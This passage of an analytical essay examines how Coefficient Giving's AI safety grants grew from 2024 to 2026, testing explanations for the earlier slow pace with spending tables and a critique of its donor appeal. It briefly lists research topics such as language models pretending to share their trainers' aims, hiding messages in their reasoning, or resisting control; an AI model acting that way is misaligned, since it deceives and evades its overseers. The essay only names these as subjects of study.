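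Berger's own beliefs may have mattered too. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that he joined to work on global health and was a bit sceptical of the focus on AI risk. In the Coefficient Giving letter of March 2026, Berger wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down. This fits his account of an organisation that was slow to change its mind, though he didn't say that his expectation had held down the budget.

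### How much did spending rise?

The table gives the funder's own figures, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 46 | 157 | |
| Technical research, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 (expected) |

Berger first estimated technical spending in 2024 at $50 million, while a recruitment post, *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy*, gives $40 million, excluding governance and capacity building. By either figure, technical spending at least tripled in 2025. If the technical grants are part of the broader total, the rest of that total grew by about 59%, from $122 million to $194 million. Spending therefore rose fastest in the area where Berger had admitted being slow.

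The increase in 2026 was even larger. Coefficient Giving reported in September that it had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. A billion dollars would be about 5% of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth by Fortune's 2025 estimate, compared with less than 1% in 2024. However, some of the money may come from other donors.

These totals are commitments, and some will take years to spend, so actual research will grow more slowly than the totals. The 2026 total includes more than $70 million over two years recommended for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they resist, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The largest grant, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

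The speed of the rise seems to have surprised the funder. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because his staff would spend some of their time creating organisations that could use more money later. Six months later, AI giving was on course to nearly triple. If the people running the programme could misjudge the coming months by that much, there is reason for some doubt about their earlier impressions of how much money the field could use.

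### The 2025 call for proposals

The public call in early 2025 was the most direct test of whether good technical projects existed. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, staff expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could fund anything from computing costs to a new research organisation. Staff welcomed applications from researchers who had barely thought about the subject, and described the call as "partly an experiment to inform us about the demand for funding".

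Coefficient Giving's accounts of this experiment don't give the number of applications, the share that succeeded or the total awarded. Berger wrote that the call helped raise technical giving to $157 million across more than 200 grants, but that total includes grants made outside the call. The total therefore doesn't show that the call drew four times as much good work as the staff had planned for.

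Indirect evidence suggests that demand was strong. Coefficient Giving's November 2025 job advert, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, mentions "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year. The team had only three grantmakers and was triaging promising proposals aggressively because it couldn't investigate them all. It wanted more staff partly to reopen its call for proposals, perhaps permanently.

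A proposal that looks promising at first may look worse on inspection, as the Future Fund found in 2022. Some of the money also went to groups the funder already knew. Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant from the call to Redwood Research, for collaborations with outside researchers. Without a list of all the awards, it is hard to tell how many recipients were new to the field.

### Could the money have gone out earlier?

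If the defence is right about how scarce good projects were in 2024, it is surprising that spending tripled within a year. At Berger's estimate of 50% annual growth in good projects, $46 million of worthwhile technical work in 2024 would have become $69 million in 2025, less than half of what Open Philanthropy granted that year.

The table shows how much technical work would have been worth funding in earlier years if the amount was $157 million in 2025 and had grown by 50% a year or doubled every year. The figures for actual grants in 2022 and 2023 are Cotra's rough estimates, and the 2023 figure only covers grants up to October. All figures are in millions of dollars.

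| Year | Actual technical grants | Worth funding, at 50% growth | Worth funding, if supply doubled yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25 | 47 | 20 |
| 2023 | 25 | 70 | 39 |
| 2024 | 46 | 105 | 79 |
| 2025 | 157 | 157 | 157 |

Both growth rates give a large shortfall in 2024, $59 million at one rate and $33 million at the other. Whether there was a shortfall in 2022 depends on the rate. Neither rate gives a shortfall in 2016, which was also the result of the similar calculation from the 2022 grants. The method is crude, but the results are consistent with Berger's view of where the mistake lies.

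The main weakness is that a dollar may have bought less in 2025. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. It may also have lowered its funding bar, though outsiders can't observe this. Even if half of the $111 million increase paid for higher research costs or weaker projects, the amount of good work would still have more than doubled in a year, so there was probably some backlog.

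The supply of researchers had also grown a great deal. Berger reports that MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and admits 4–7% of applicants, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications for each cohort. McAleese counted 460 applications for the summer 2023 cohort. Coefficient Giving says AI progress has significantly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety. Many of the people who applied in 2025 would not have applied in 2018, no matter how much money was available.

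Better models led to new research topics as well as more researchers. The call listed 21 areas and marked eight as favourites. Nearly all of these eight involve experiments on recent models, such as checking whether a language model pretends to share its trainers' aims or hides messages in its written reasoning. Conceptual work on the risks and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence depend much less on current models, and both were among the three areas for which the funder set a high bar. A call on the same terms in 2017 would have attracted few applicants, since most of its subject matter didn't exist yet.

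Still, the 2021 call had produced at least $14.5 million of awards before ChatGPT came out, more than a third of what the 2025 call was meant to spend. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals on narrower subjects, such as benchmarks for AI agents and the real-world effects of language models, but it didn't make another broad call for technical safety research until 2025. The number of good applicants is unlikely to have fallen in between. ChatGPT, training programmes and better models can explain much of the difference between 2017 and 2025, but they don't explain the gap of more than three years between broad calls, which was partly due to Cotra's lack of time to read applications.

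### How three people tripled the grants

The expansion also shows that the number of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy didn't set a fixed limit on its spending, though a shortage of them had been one explanation for its earlier pace. Over most of 2023, Cotra handled about $25 million of technical grants by herself. In 2025, a team that had three grantmakers in November made $157 million of these grants, or about $52 million per grantmaker. Other staff may have helped, and a larger grant doesn't take proportionately longer to assess.

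Part of the gain came from simpler procedures. Open Philanthropy changed its approval process for the 2025 call to let the team move faster. By 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation with him. None of this depended on the senior hire Open Philanthropy had failed to make, and the organization could have tried similar changes in 2022 or 2023.

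It has also found a way to use less experienced people. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for fellows to work as junior grantmakers, who help lead investigations and plan new organisations. Berger is less keen on regranting, because moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's doesn't necessarily save much. That objection applies less to the Future Fund's regranting programme, which relied on the judgement of more than 100 outsiders.

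Staff time was nonetheless a constraint both before and after the expansion. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving called it the main obstacle to doing more, and said there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Berger and Oehlsen had described a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck" the year before. Yet the broader AI total was by then heading for about six times its 2024 level. A funder short of staff and grantees may still be able to spend far more, so these shortages before 2023 don't show that they determined the size of the budget.

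Faster decisions may lead to worse grants. There is no independent assessment of the 2025 awards, and many of the funded projects are still under way, since typical projects under the call were expected to last between six months and two years. Berger himself wrote that it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out.

### Can other donors do 2–5 times as much good?

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving appealed for more donors to AI safety. It claimed that it could typically point them to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants that Good Ventures still makes. If this is right, good work remained unfunded even after the expansion had begun.

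Berger's rule of thumb is that doubling the money in a field halves the value of the last dollar. By that rule, the neglected projects would need 2–5 times their current funding before another dollar for them did no more good than the last dollar Good Ventures spends.

But most of the reasons given for the advantage concern who the donor is. Good Ventures declines some grants that its advisers consider outstanding, for example to some conservative groups working on AI policy. Policy organisations also gain credibility from having several funders, especially local ones or ones who share their politics. Good Ventures could decide to fund the grants it now declines, but spending faster wouldn't give these organisations a second, independent funder. Another argument in the appeal is that AI safety as a whole is short of money. That may be true, but a general shortage would also raise the value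 of Good Ventures' own last dollar, so it can't explain why an outsider's dollar should do more.

Matching makes the multiple easy to misread. Some grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept another from Good Ventures. Let v be the value of a dollar to such a grantee, relative to a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grant. Together the two dollars are worth 2v, but Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar elsewhere for a value of 1, so the outside donor contributes 2v − 1. If the grantee is only as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, v is 1 and the contribution is also 1, so the match adds nothing. A contribution of 2–5 requires v to be between 1.5 and 3.

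Coefficient Giving published the estimate without a calculation while it was trying to attract donors. "Typically able to recommend" also describes the best opportunities its staff can find for a particular donor, so the claim could be true if there were a few outstanding opportunities but no large pool of neglected work. The comparison is with Good Ventures' spending in late 2025, so it can't be applied to 2018.

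The same appeal also contains more useful evidence about the slow period. Coefficient Giving repeated that it had been slow to act on the rising value of technical research, and said it was glad that a newer funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been giving independently before Coefficient Giving expanded. Another funder had therefore found technical work worth supporting while Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, was still hesitating.

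### What the expansion can't settle

Too much changed between 2022 and 2025 to attribute the higher spending to any one cause. Models improved, the public became interested, Moskovitz's wealth recovered, and Open Philanthropy got new leaders and a new technical team. There was also no similar field to compare with, where researchers had the same models and public attention but no extra money.

Better information about the applicants would help show when the backlog formed. If many of those who won grants in 2025 had finished their doctorates by 2020, or had previously been refused funding, the backlog had existed for years. If most had entered the field after ChatGPT's release, the defenders would have a stronger case. Coefficient Giving could probably work this out from its own records.

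The years before 2021 are the hardest to judge, because the 2025 money went mainly to research that wasn't possible then. Training is the exception. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a Stanford student project that later became MATS, which had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. MATS says that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger discloses that his wife works there.) Coefficient Giving explained its hurry in 2026 by saying that organisations need time to hire and grow, so money was worth more to them then than it would be two years later. The same was true in 2019. But Berger picked MATS because it succeeded, and a fair estimate of what earlier training grants could have achieved would have to include the funded student projects that failed.
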